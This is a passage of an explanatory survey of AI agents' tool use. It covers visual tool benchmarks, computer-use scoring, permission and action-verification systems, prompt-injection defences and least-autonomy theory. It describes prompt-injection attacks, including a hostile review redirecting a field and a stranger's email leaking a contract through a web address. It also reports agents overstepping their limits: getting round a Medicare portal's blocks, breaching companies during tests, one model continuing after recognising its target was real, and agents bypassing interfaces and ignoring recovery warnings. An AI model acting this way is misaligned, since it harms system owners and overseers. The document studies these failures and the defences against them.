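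A is the number of interactions the agent used, and H is the number in a human's shortest solution. If H is 3 and A is 11, the agent's overthinking score is 8 / 4 = 2.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best model, getting 56.3% of the tasks right overall. Its score on the hardest level was 23.0% according to the *Agentic-MME* paper, but 33.3% according to the project site. Wei and colleagues blame the drop mainly on unreliable multi-step planning and imprecise tool use, since the leading models already know a great deal.

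The way annotators wrote the tasks lends some support to this. They asked a leading model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe a whole image and looked for details that it missed or made up. They then cropped or otherwise processed the image and kept the detail if the model could now read it. So a model that fails one of these tasks may well be able to read the detail, but may not find the right crop or may make a mistake afterwards. The benchmark can't show how often ordinary questions need a crop, because its designers deliberately looked for cases that do.

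### Making a file and checking it

Some tasks are impossible without tools because the user wants a finished file. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also known as MM-ToolBench, tests agents on a total of 100 such jobs and customer-service requests. For each task, agents get the relevant tools from a set of 324, which they call directly through MCP servers, whereas OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use.

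One task asks for a hotel welcome presentation in the style of an existing template. The agent is instructed to study the template first, then check the finished slides for consistency and adjust them if necessary. A model with no tools could write the text for the slides but couldn't produce the file, so it would score zero, and the tool gap for such tasks equals the score with tools.

The scoring is strict. Each task has several criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to get any credit:

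S = e<sub>1</sub> × e<sub>2</sub> × … × e<sub>m</sub>

Each e is 1 if the agent meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A presentation with accurate text but overlapping boxes can therefore score zero.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus completed 41 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 32, and people completed 94. The published percentages imply ten hard customer-service tasks and 13 hard creative ones, and no model completed more than two in either group.

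Liu and colleagues found that the most common problems were choosing the wrong tool and passing tools the wrong arguments. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of their failures came from misreading images, audio or video and from not checking their work. In one failed task, an agent created slides with overlapping parts and didn't notice because it never looked at them. It could have caught this with a tool that turns slides into images. In another, the agent failed to line up a speech transcript with the video and picked the wrong frame as evidence.

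This complicates the case for training models to make fewer calls. If the slides look fine, the call that displays them changes nothing in the final file, and a reward that penalizes every call, like the one used to train Metis, would discourage it. Across many tasks, though, such calls would catch mistakes like the overlapping layout. A developer who wants to discourage needless crops would have to make an exception for checks of finished work.

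Some of the difficulty may also come from the surrounding software. Liu and colleagues dropped about half of their roughly 200 candidate cases, partly because some tools weren't reliable enough to complete them. The harness can also affect scores.

### Results that a model can use

A tool may return the right information in a form that the model can't use. For instance, some vision programs estimate the distance to each part of a scene and return the result as another image. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua (2026) argues that models often get little from such images because they work better with language, and proposes rewriting the tool's output as text.

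The effect was large on HardBLINK, a test in which the model has to choose among three, four or five points in an image. Each row compares the same model with and without the rewritten output:

| Model | Without | With | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 52.42% | 81.45% | +29.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.65% | 77.68% | +22.03 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 40.59% | 69.89% | +29.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.04% | 61.02% | +13.98 |
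| InternVL3.5-2B | 29.57% | 32.25% | +2.68 |

These gains are far larger than any from cropping, even for two models with only 4 billion parameters. The earlier finding that small models get little from image tools may apply mainly to tools that return another view of the same picture. A program that measures something the model judges poorly and gives the result in words can be much more useful. But the smallest model improved very little, and did slightly worse on the questions with three points.

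HardBLINK is also a narrow test. An agent given an ordinary photograph has to work out which measurement would help and whether to trust it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests tasks that can't be solved at a single glance. Three people averaged 96.1% on them. Models did much worse, and much of the gap remained even when they wrote and ran their own vision code. The code was unreliable on realistic images, and a model has to perceive an image well to notice that its code has failed.

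### Gains that a better model makes unnecessary

Two easier tasks from Agentic-MME show why gains from search are likely to last longer than gains from cropping. In the first, the model must find the price of a salad tray in a photograph. Cropping the image helps if the model can't read the label, but a model with better vision could read it in the original. In the second, the model must identify a shopping mall from indirect clues in a photograph and find out which of its restaurants closed in March 2025. The photograph doesn't contain the answer, so a model whose training data ended before the closure would have to search for it, however good its vision.

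Tools let a model solve more tasks when they supply something it can't produce itself, such as a recent fact, a precise measurement or a finished file. The model must still read the image correctly and be able to use the result. Tools help much less when they only give the model another look at something it can already see. As models improve, they can solve more tasks on their own. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro solved 38 AgentVista tasks that its predecessor had failed. The gain from tools measured on one model may therefore not apply to the next.

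The removal tests on AgentVista and VisualToolBench all used models from 2025, so the gaps they measured may already have changed. Of the four large benchmarks here, only VisualToolBench has published results showing a newer model far ahead of the original leader. The best scores on the other three come from papers published between February and May 2026, and are better treated as a minimum for current models than as a maximum.

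## Operating a computer through its screen

AgentVista and TOBench gave models tools that developers had made for them. But most software has menus, buttons and forms for people, and much of it has no named tools that a model can call. With computer use, a model can operate almost any program through one general tool that takes screenshots, clicks and types. A click gives very little information about its effect, though, so computer use is harder for the model to do well and harder for anyone else to supervise.

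### From screenshot to click

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, describe a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into the Description field of a product page. The agent works through a cycle:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input, next to the owner's instruction and the record of earlier steps.
2. The model decides what to do next, in this case to type the review into the Description field.
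3. It locates the field in the picture and turns the decision into commands: a click at a point inside the field, then the keystrokes.
4. The harness carries out the commands.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model ends the task.

Choudhary and colleagues call the second step action generation and the third visual grounding, and write them as

a<sub>t</sub> = Generate(U, H<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>)<br>
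ℓ<sub>t</sub> = Ground(a<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>)

Here U is the user's instruction, H<sub>t</sub> the history, o<sub>t</sub> what the agent sees, a<sub>t</sub> the intended action and ℓ<sub>t</sub> the list of commands. One model often does both jobs in a single pass. Because the screenshot is an input to both lines, a misleading one can change what the agent decides to do, or only where it clicks.

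The tool is usually very simple. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) reproduces a schema for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models in which the only action is a left click at a pair of coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 999. A click at (500, 250) lands halfway across the screen and a quarter of the way down, regardless of what is there. The schema in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds double-clicks and drags, which also use coordinates.

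After a click, an agent usually gets no result beyond the next screenshot. The instructions for one agent, which *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reprints, therefore advise it to wait and take another screenshot if a window doesn't open. Chen and colleagues distinguish taking a screenshot from verification, which means judging whether the screenshot shows that the action worked. Of the 64 benchmarks for computer and robot agents that they reviewed, only three explicitly tested verification, and five tested whether an agent could anticipate what an action would do.

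### Clicks compared with named calls

If the shop offered a named interface, the agent could do the same job in one call, perhaps `update_product` with the product's number, the field name and the new text. The server could reject a misspelt field name and confirm that it had saved the change. Through the screen, the agent has to click the field, enter the text, find and click the Save button, and then judge from the next screenshot whether the save worked.

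According to *Tactile* (2026), screenshots show what a person would see and work even with programs that expose little of their structure, but they usually don't show whether a control is enabled, selected or ready to respond. After a failed click, it can also be hard to tell whether the agent picked the wrong control, used the wrong kind of action or misjudged the result.

Agents can often choose between using the screen and using code, because a desktop computer has a command line as well as windows. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested several models on long office tasks. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, program interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen, at about 37% each.

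Bypassing the screen can also cause errors. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible program and kept the spreadsheet's structure intact, but it missed one of the approvals that belonged in the order.

### Where the loop breaks

Clicking the wrong thing accounts for a small share of agents' failures in practice. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged that the agent was at fault in 122 and looked for the earliest mistake that caused each of those failures.

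| Earliest decisive mistake | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | 29.5% |
| Stopped too early or checked the result badly | 12 | 9.8% |
| Planned badly, for example by ignoring a requirement | 43 | 35.2% |
| Chose the wrong control, passed bad arguments or lost information | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Only nine of the 17 execution errors involved the wrong control or coordinates. Far more often, agents failed to notice that something had gone wrong. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". These proportions are approximate, because the two models that first labelled the trajectories agreed only moderately about causes, and human reviewers had to settle many cases.

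A harness could check for the most common mistake without using a model. It would compare successive screenshots and flag any action the agent repeated while the screen stayed the same. Dong and colleagues propose this check but did not test it, and they expect slow-loading pages to cause false alarms.

Layouts can also change between the screenshot and the click. In a travel-booking task in OSWorld 2.0, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button moves before the click arrives, so the click lands on whatever is now at the old position. More accurate vision wouldn't solve this, but a named call to close the pop-up would work wherever the pop-up was.

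Sending several actions at once may make the problem worse, because the later actions rely on a screenshot taken before the first action unless the agent takes a new one within the batch. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send actions in batches, it averaged 482 tool calls over 103 turns per task, or between four and five calls per turn.

The agents did little to catch their own errors. XLANG Lab sorted their activity into categories and found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of it for every model examined. On an expense claim, an agent could read the rules, compare the bank charges and submit the form, yet leave wrong entries in it.

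### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, filling in an outdated web form, gathering evidence from an email account and a bank, and responding to a message that arrives while it is working. In the main tests, each agent saw the computer through screenshots and could take up to 500 steps.

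Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the scoring software compares with the final state of the computer. Binary accuracy, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines it, counts only tasks with a perfect score. Partial accuracy is the average score over all tasks, so an agent gets credit for work it did not finish. The two measures give very different pictures of the same runs:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
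|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

The first three models could send several actions at once, while the other two sent one at a time. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so which model appears better can depend on the measure.

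OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial scoring. Comparing Astra's score with Opus's 20.6%, which doesn't use partial scoring, would greatly overstate the improvement. Even the two partial scores may not be strictly comparable, because the harness and settings affect the result. For example, Opus's partial score fell to 49.3% when it had to send one action at a time.

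A partial score doesn't reveal how many tasks the agent finished. If b is the share it completed and q is its average score on the rest, then

partial score = b + (1 − b) × q

Claude Opus 4.8's average score on its unfinished tasks, q, works out to about 43%. If GPT-6 Astra had the same average, it would have completed about 52% of the benchmark. With an average of 65%, it would have completed about 22%, hardly more than Opus.

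Other recent results are also hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness*, from August 2026, lets the agent run shell commands as well as operate the screen, so its scores reflect both the model and the extra tool. In October, Choudhary and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. An ordinary computer-use agent completed an average of 55.12% of the tasks. That figure may be too low, because Dong and colleagues audited 23 WebArena failures and found that the benchmark's checker had rejected acceptable answers in five of them.

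Models do much worse on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a verified version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

The completion rate doesn't measure the effects of unfinished tasks, which matter for oversight. An agent that abandons an expense claim halfway may already have uploaded documents, altered records or sent a message, and someone may then have to undo these actions.

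### The missing meaning of a click

Suppose a company wants a person to approve every payment. If the agent pays through a named tool, the harness can detect the call to `send_payment` and show the person the amount and recipient. If the agent pays through the screen, it sends a left click at, say, (812, 640), and the call looks the same whether the button there reads "Next page" or "Pay now". A rule based on tool names has to treat both clicks alike. If it allows them, the payment goes through without approval. Requiring approval for every click would be unworkable on tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, where agents averaged between 150 and 600 tool calls each.

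The harness needs the screenshot to tell the clicks apart, and even the label on the button may not be enough, because "Confirm" can save a display setting or transfer money, depending on the pages before it. Anyone who reviews the agent's actions afterwards has the same problem. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 trajectories, the verdict changed on 12 of them for one model judge and on 13 for the other. Some products don't let users set permission rules at all. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found no way to set permission policies for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode when they tried it in the early summer of 2026.

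Guarding only the screen would leave an agent other ways to take the same action. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent sharing a code repository with someone, which it could do through a dialog box, a typed command, an application programming interface (API), a script or an MCP server.

Agents switch to another method when they get stuck. In 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, XLANG Lab found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Many of these shortcuts may be harmless, and some are efficient, but they also skip warnings meant for the user. After meeting an unexpected prompt, one agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its messages about recovering documents.

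Zhu and Wang propose judging an action by its effect rather than its form. Their system translates each click, command or call into a standard description that includes the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. It then applies a policy to that description, so the decision on sharing a repository is the same whichever route is used. If the policy allows the action, the system issues a ticket for that route only. Just before the change becomes permanent, the system translates the action again and checks that nothing relevant has changed since the approval.

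The protocol's reference version covers 12 kinds of effect through each of five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. In 3,464 test runs, it carried out 1,152 actions and refused 2,312, and an independent checking program accepted every run. These tests show that the protocol follows its own rules in a prepared setting. The guarantees apply only to registered routes, and listing every button and command on an ordinary office computer would be a very large job.

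### Checking an action before it runs

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, recover the meaning of a tap from the app itself. Their system, VeriSafe Agent, first has a language model translate the user's request into logical rules. If the user asks for a table at restaurant R before 7 pm, the main rule reads roughly as follows:

RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true) → Reserve

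The sign ∧ means "and", so every condition on the left must hold before the agent may reserve. The app's developer adds a few lines of code to the important buttons. Before the app acts on the agent's tap, this code intercepts it and reports what it would change. If the agent has selected restaurant S by mistake, the first condition is false and the system can block the reservation.

The system applies the rules with two levels of strictness. For ordinary steps, a false condition only produces a warning, because the agent may still be on its way to the right state. An agent ordering three apples, for instance, has to pass through one and two. If the agent repeats the step after the warning, the system lets it proceed. For critical steps such as the reservation, every condition must hold, even if the agent repeats the step.

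Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 mobile apps. Half the instructions matched a recorded sequence of actions, and half had a detail changed so that the recording no longer matched. VeriSafe Agent classified between 94.3% and 98.33% correctly, depending on the version. The better version wrongly rejected four of the 150 correct sequences and missed one of the 150 incorrect ones. That version started with stored conditions that had worked for earlier requests, which it would not have in an unfamiliar app.

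The checks also helped the agent succeed more often. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 10 of 25 harder instructions by itself, and 19 or 23 with feedback from VeriSafe Agent, depending on the version.

The researchers compared VeriSafe Agent with asking a second model to review each action. When that model had to predict the effect of a tap, it wrongly objected to 60% of the correct sequences on the harder instructions. Reviewing the screen after the tap worked about as well as VeriSafe Agent on simple tasks, but by then the agent may already have made a payment.

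One important weakness is that someone has to define each app's states. For this test, the researchers annotated the screens by hand because the commercial apps' source code was not available. The other is that the agent itself marks which actions are critical. If it mistakes a purchase button for a harmless one, the strict check doesn't run, and the weaker check only gives a warning, which can't stop an agent that tries again. A developer could prevent this by marking the purchase button as critical in the app, so that the strict check runs even if the agent misreads the button.

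### Prompt injection through the screen

These checks have to cope with other people's attempts to steer the agent as well as honest mistakes. A screen often shows a program's controls alongside text and images from strangers, such as reviews, messages and advertisements, any of which can carry a prompt injection. In the shop owner's task, the review might contain a request to paste the text into the Title field. A person would recognise this as part of the review, but the model might obey it.

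An attacker can also change where the agent clicks without changing what it decides to click. For example, the agent correctly chooses the Description field, but a misleading advertisement causes it to click inside the Title field. Nothing in the image needs to read as an instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands could miss the attack, and the agent's stated reasoning would look normal.

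Hiding strangers' content from the agent would prevent both attacks, but the agent would then be unable to see the review it has to copy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses this with two models. One writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before seeing the screen. The other looks at screenshots and answers the questions in the plan but can't rewrite it. If a further check detects signs of an attack, the system stops.

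Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, plans one step at a time instead. It covers the untrusted parts of the page with labelled placeholders, and the model writes a short program for the next action based on what remains visible. For the review, the program gets the text from the placeholder and types it into the Description field. A separate model reads the review and returns its text as plain data. The agent finds the field on the masked page, where the advertisement can't mislead it. Like other rules on the flow of data, this limits what a stranger's text can influence without anyone having to recognise an attack.

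The researchers ran each of the 400 WebArena tasks five times with each of the three models, for 6,000 runs of Secure-CUA in total:

| Agent | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 55.12% |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% |
| Agent with a complete plan made in advance | 13.17% |

Planning one step at a time lowered performance by less than two points, whereas a fixed plan failed on most tasks, probably because a planner that hasn't seen the page can't anticipate enough of what will appear on it. Choudhary and colleagues tested this competing design themselves. More importantly, none of these runs included an attack. The figures measure how much the defence reduces performance in ordinary use, and the case for its security rests on a mathematical proof. Separate benchmarks such as VPI-Bench, WASP and RedTeamCUA do test agents against hostile content.

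The proof assumes that the system can distinguish trusted parts of the screen from untrusted ones. On a shopping website, the underlying page structure can separate the shop's own controls from a customer's review. For a desktop program that provides only pixels, the system would need another method, and any hostile material in the trusted part would reach the model directly.

The defence also cannot detect false data. If the owner asks the agent to withdraw any product that customers describe as unsafe, a false review can still get a product withdrawn, because the owner has told the agent to act on what reviews say.

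## How tools and credentials widen what a model can do

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do, since a single computer-use tool gives it access to almost every program on the machine. Developers deliberately expand what an agent can do when they give it tools that write data as well as tools that read it. An agent can also do more without new tools by combining tool calls, using the credentials of the person it works for, or passing work to other agents that have their own access.

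### From reading to writing

About half of the public MCP tools in Stein's census only read data. Stein also collected download counts, and these give a different picture:

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses data) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something) | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the increase came from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

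These figures show what developers install, which may differ from what agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download counts, and the counts leave out tools that run remotely or are built into a chatbot. Each installation of a server also counts as one use of every tool on it. A popular browser server with many action tools therefore adds a lot to the action share, even if agents mostly use it to read pages.

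Most action tools support work with moderate consequences, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, public tools usually handle the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Private tools may handle riskier work, and Stein treats the census as a lower bound.

### Harmless calls in combination

An agent can leak private data even if none of its tools can edit a file or send a message. Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail and files and open web addresses. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find a certain contract among the user's files and open a web address with the contract's text added to the end. The instruction could also be inside an attached picture.

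If the model mistakes this for a request from its user, it reads the contract and opens the address. Opening a page sends its address to the website, so the stranger who runs the website gets the text in that address, even though each tool worked as described.

Two of this assistant's three tools are enough for a leak, as long as one of them opens web addresses. Removing the mail tool would not make the assistant safe, because a web page can also contain a stranger's instructions. Removing the file tool would protect the contract but not the mail, which is also private.

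Parkinson and colleagues describe the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which others have named the "lethal trifecta", as a property of an agent's combined access rather than any single call. They cite a report that an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Withdrawing access halfway through a task may not help, because whatever the agent has already read stays in the model's input. They therefore propose treating a session as exposed to private data until its entire context is gone.

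The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. An agent with ten tools can make

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

different ordered sequences of five calls, if it can use the same tool more than once. Someone who reviews the tools one by one examines ten items. An eleventh tool adds one item to the review and 61,051 sequences to what the agent could do. The true number is far larger, because each call can also have different arguments.

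A reviewer could ask three questions about each tool instead of reading 100,000 sequences, most of which are harmless and many of which differ only in their order. The questions are whether the tool brings in strangers' content, whether it reads private data, and whether it can send anything out. Ten tools require 30 judgements, and any set of tools that covers all three properties needs a closer look. This method only works for dangers that somebody has already thought of. It also helps little with a browser or a code interpreter, which can have all three properties by itself.

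### Borrowed credentials

A reviewer can't tell from a tool's name alone what it lets a model do. A file tool may open a single folder with one credential and a whole company's records with another. An agent may have its own identity, but it often acts with its user's credentials, and people's accounts tend to allow much more than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts and other identities used only 1% of their permissions. In another study they cite, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than necessary.

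Unused permissions matter more when the holder is an agent than when it is a person who never notices them, because an agent looking for another way to finish a task may well try them. An agent may also use more power than it needs from the start. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, which covered 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less powerful one would have been enough.

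The model usually has information about its tools but not about how much access it has. The person or system that issues a credential sets its scope in advance. A credential limited to reading one repository would have prevented the GitHub leak, but the user's next task might require changing code or working in a different repository, so users have a reason to grant broad access once and leave it in place.

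### Passing work to other agents

An agent that can delegate work may benefit from other agents' access. In the mail example, a developer might take away the assistant's file tool but let it ask a second agent to look things up. If the second agent can read files and returns the contract's text, the leak is possible again, although neither agent has all three tools. Parkinson and colleagues propose that helper agents inherit the session's history, so that delegation can't reset it. They acknowledge that this can't track data passed to an unrelated agent.

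Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions individually misses risks of this kind. An agent that cannot open sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access to it, and an agent's reach depends partly on which other agents it can influence. Parisel would keep least privilege and add a second test, "least autonomy", for the combined authority that agents could have.

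The theory starts by arranging a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions and departments below it. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. D is 0 if the two have only the company as a whole in common, so actions in distant parts of the company are far apart.

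Next, Parisel draws a link from one agent to another if the first can influence the second, either by writing something it reads or by exchanging messages with it. The link counts only if the largest distance between the actions involved reaches a threshold that the company sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents it can influence, directly or through others, can do.

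A company passes the test if every agent's effective autonomy stays within a set budget, the company has authorised every link, and no agent has a dangerous pair of powers, such as being able to both influence another agent and approve that agent's access.

In Parisel's example, a finance agent can make wire transfers and write to a queue of signing approvals. An engineering agent can read that queue and a release manifest, which lists the contents of a software release. The greatest distance between their actions is 1.75 × 2<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.22, well within the budget of 0.5, so both agents would pass a check of their individual spans. But an approval that the finance agent writes to the queue can unlock the manifest for the engineering agent, so the test flags the pair under its last condition.

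### Testing the assumptions of least autonomy

Parisel works through only this invented company and does not test the theory on real agents. The example's outcome also depends heavily on the threshold, which is 0.21875, exactly the distance between the two agents' furthest actions. If the company raised it to 0.22, three of the four links and both dangerous pairs would disappear, even though the agents' access would not change.

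The theory can also overstate what an agent can do. It counts an agent as able to do everything that the agents it influences can do, although in practice those agents might refuse or have no way to pass the results back. Parisel chose this cautious assumption deliberately. But the theory also treats messages as a route for influence in both directions, so if every agent in a company exchanged messages with one coordinator, and all those links passed the threshold, every agent would count as able to do everything that any of them could. That result would not help a reviewer find the dangerous agents.

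In other cases the theory misses too much. Under the theory, the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The theory also doesn't account for the order of actions, although in the mail example the leak happens only if the agent sees the stranger's instruction before it opens the address.

The theory could miss the mail example. The rule about pairs doesn't apply because only one agent is involved. The budget would flag the example if the reviewer had added the outside web to the tree as a separate branch, since a highly sensitive file and a web page would then be 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 apart. But it would then also flag every agent that can read such a file and open any web page, including many that people use every day.

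Good permission reviews already consider how permissions combine. Under separation of duties, a long-standing rule for human staff, the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Parisel extends this tradition to chains of agents. The mail example is enough to establish the general point about combinations, but Parisel's distances and thresholds still need to be tested on real systems.

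Any review of this kind, including the three questions about each tool, can also miss access that nobody granted, because it begins with a list of granted access. In two cases from 2026, agents got into systems that would not have been on that list.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which an agent had to research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent could use the internet, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

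After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Nobody had given it an account there. According to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent tried other methods and opened files that were not public. This happened on 18 June, or early 19 June in Australia.

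In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments. The known harm was limited, but the agent had written to a government server when its task only required reading.

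OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing past activity by its models. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The government's own systems had not detected anything.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun monitoring such tests as they run, and that Australia will require AI companies to report similar incidents.

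The number of other sites affected is less certain. Infobae refers to at least four cases of access to Australian government sites. Diario TI warns against treating every reported episode as a breach. At the health institute, for instance, an agent got around a blocked download, but the file it retrieved was already public.

### Three organisations breached during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, but those incidents began with a mistake in the test environment. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems across three organisations.

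The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to Claude's prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

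| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its production data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, then further systems at a security company | Convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
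| Internal research model (one run) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run shows how a model's access can grow during a task. An unplanned internet connection let the model publish software, the software sent back a security company's credentials, and those credentials gave the model access to more of the company's systems. A list of the credentials Anthropic had issued for the test would not have included the security company's credentials.

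Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test's setup and operation than a failure of alignment. It argues that the models had a false belief about where they were and that none pursued a goal of its own. It adds that the models ran without the safeguards on its public products, and that those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour.

That explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal. The newest model did stop, which is encouraging, but that was a single run of a different exercise, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison. At the time, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with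 METR, which evaluates AI models.

Neither developer meant to give its agents such wide access. OpenAI's agent needed only information it was allowed to see, and Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline. Once an agent is on the internet, the main thing keeping it out of other people's computers is the security of those computers, and a more skilled agent is more likely to get past it. This qualifies the earlier distinction between capability and reach, because a better model can have a wider reach than its predecessor with the same tools.

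### Which catastrophic risks depend on reach

Some catastrophic scenarios require an agent that can act, while in others a person could act on a model's advice. The table applies this distinction to several scenarios.

| Scenario | Could it happen with advice alone? | What reach adds |
|---|---|---|
| A person builds a weapon with a model's help | Yes, if the person can do the practical work | The agent could order supplies or operate equipment |
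| A model deceives or manipulates many people | Yes, through ordinary conversations | The agent could contact people who never chose to use it |
| Criminals attack computer networks | Yes, but they have to carry out the attack | The agent could attack many targets with little human work |
| An agent sabotages systems against its user's wishes | No, unless it persuades somebody to help | The agent could make the changes directly |
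| Many agents withdraw money from banks at once | Only if many people follow the same advice | The withdrawals could happen too fast for people to intervene |

Stein cites real cases of criminals using agents, including cyber espionage in 2025 with tools that run code. Agents have also deleted live databases by mistake. The bank-run scenario and other risks from many agents acting together remain mostly theoretical.

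Restricting tools would help most in the last two scenarios and least in the first two, where the model's answers can do harm without any tool. It is also less reliable against sabotage than it may appear from the table. A model with no tools could ask its user to run a command, and a user who trusted the model would run it, giving the model the access it lacked.

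## Testing for dangerous capabilities with tools available

Developers and government institutes test advanced models for skills that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or designing dangerous viruses. The results help determine whether a company releases a model and who may use it. A model's score also depends on the tools the testers supplied, the harness that ran them and how long the model could work.

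OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical setup. Astra had to predict how well different versions of a virus's outer shell would package, a task OpenAI treats as a stand-in for some kinds of risky biological design. OpenAI gave it 5,000 labelled examples, a Python environment and web search. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.600. Astra might have scored lower without Python or higher with better biological software, so the result applies to Astra with those particular tools.

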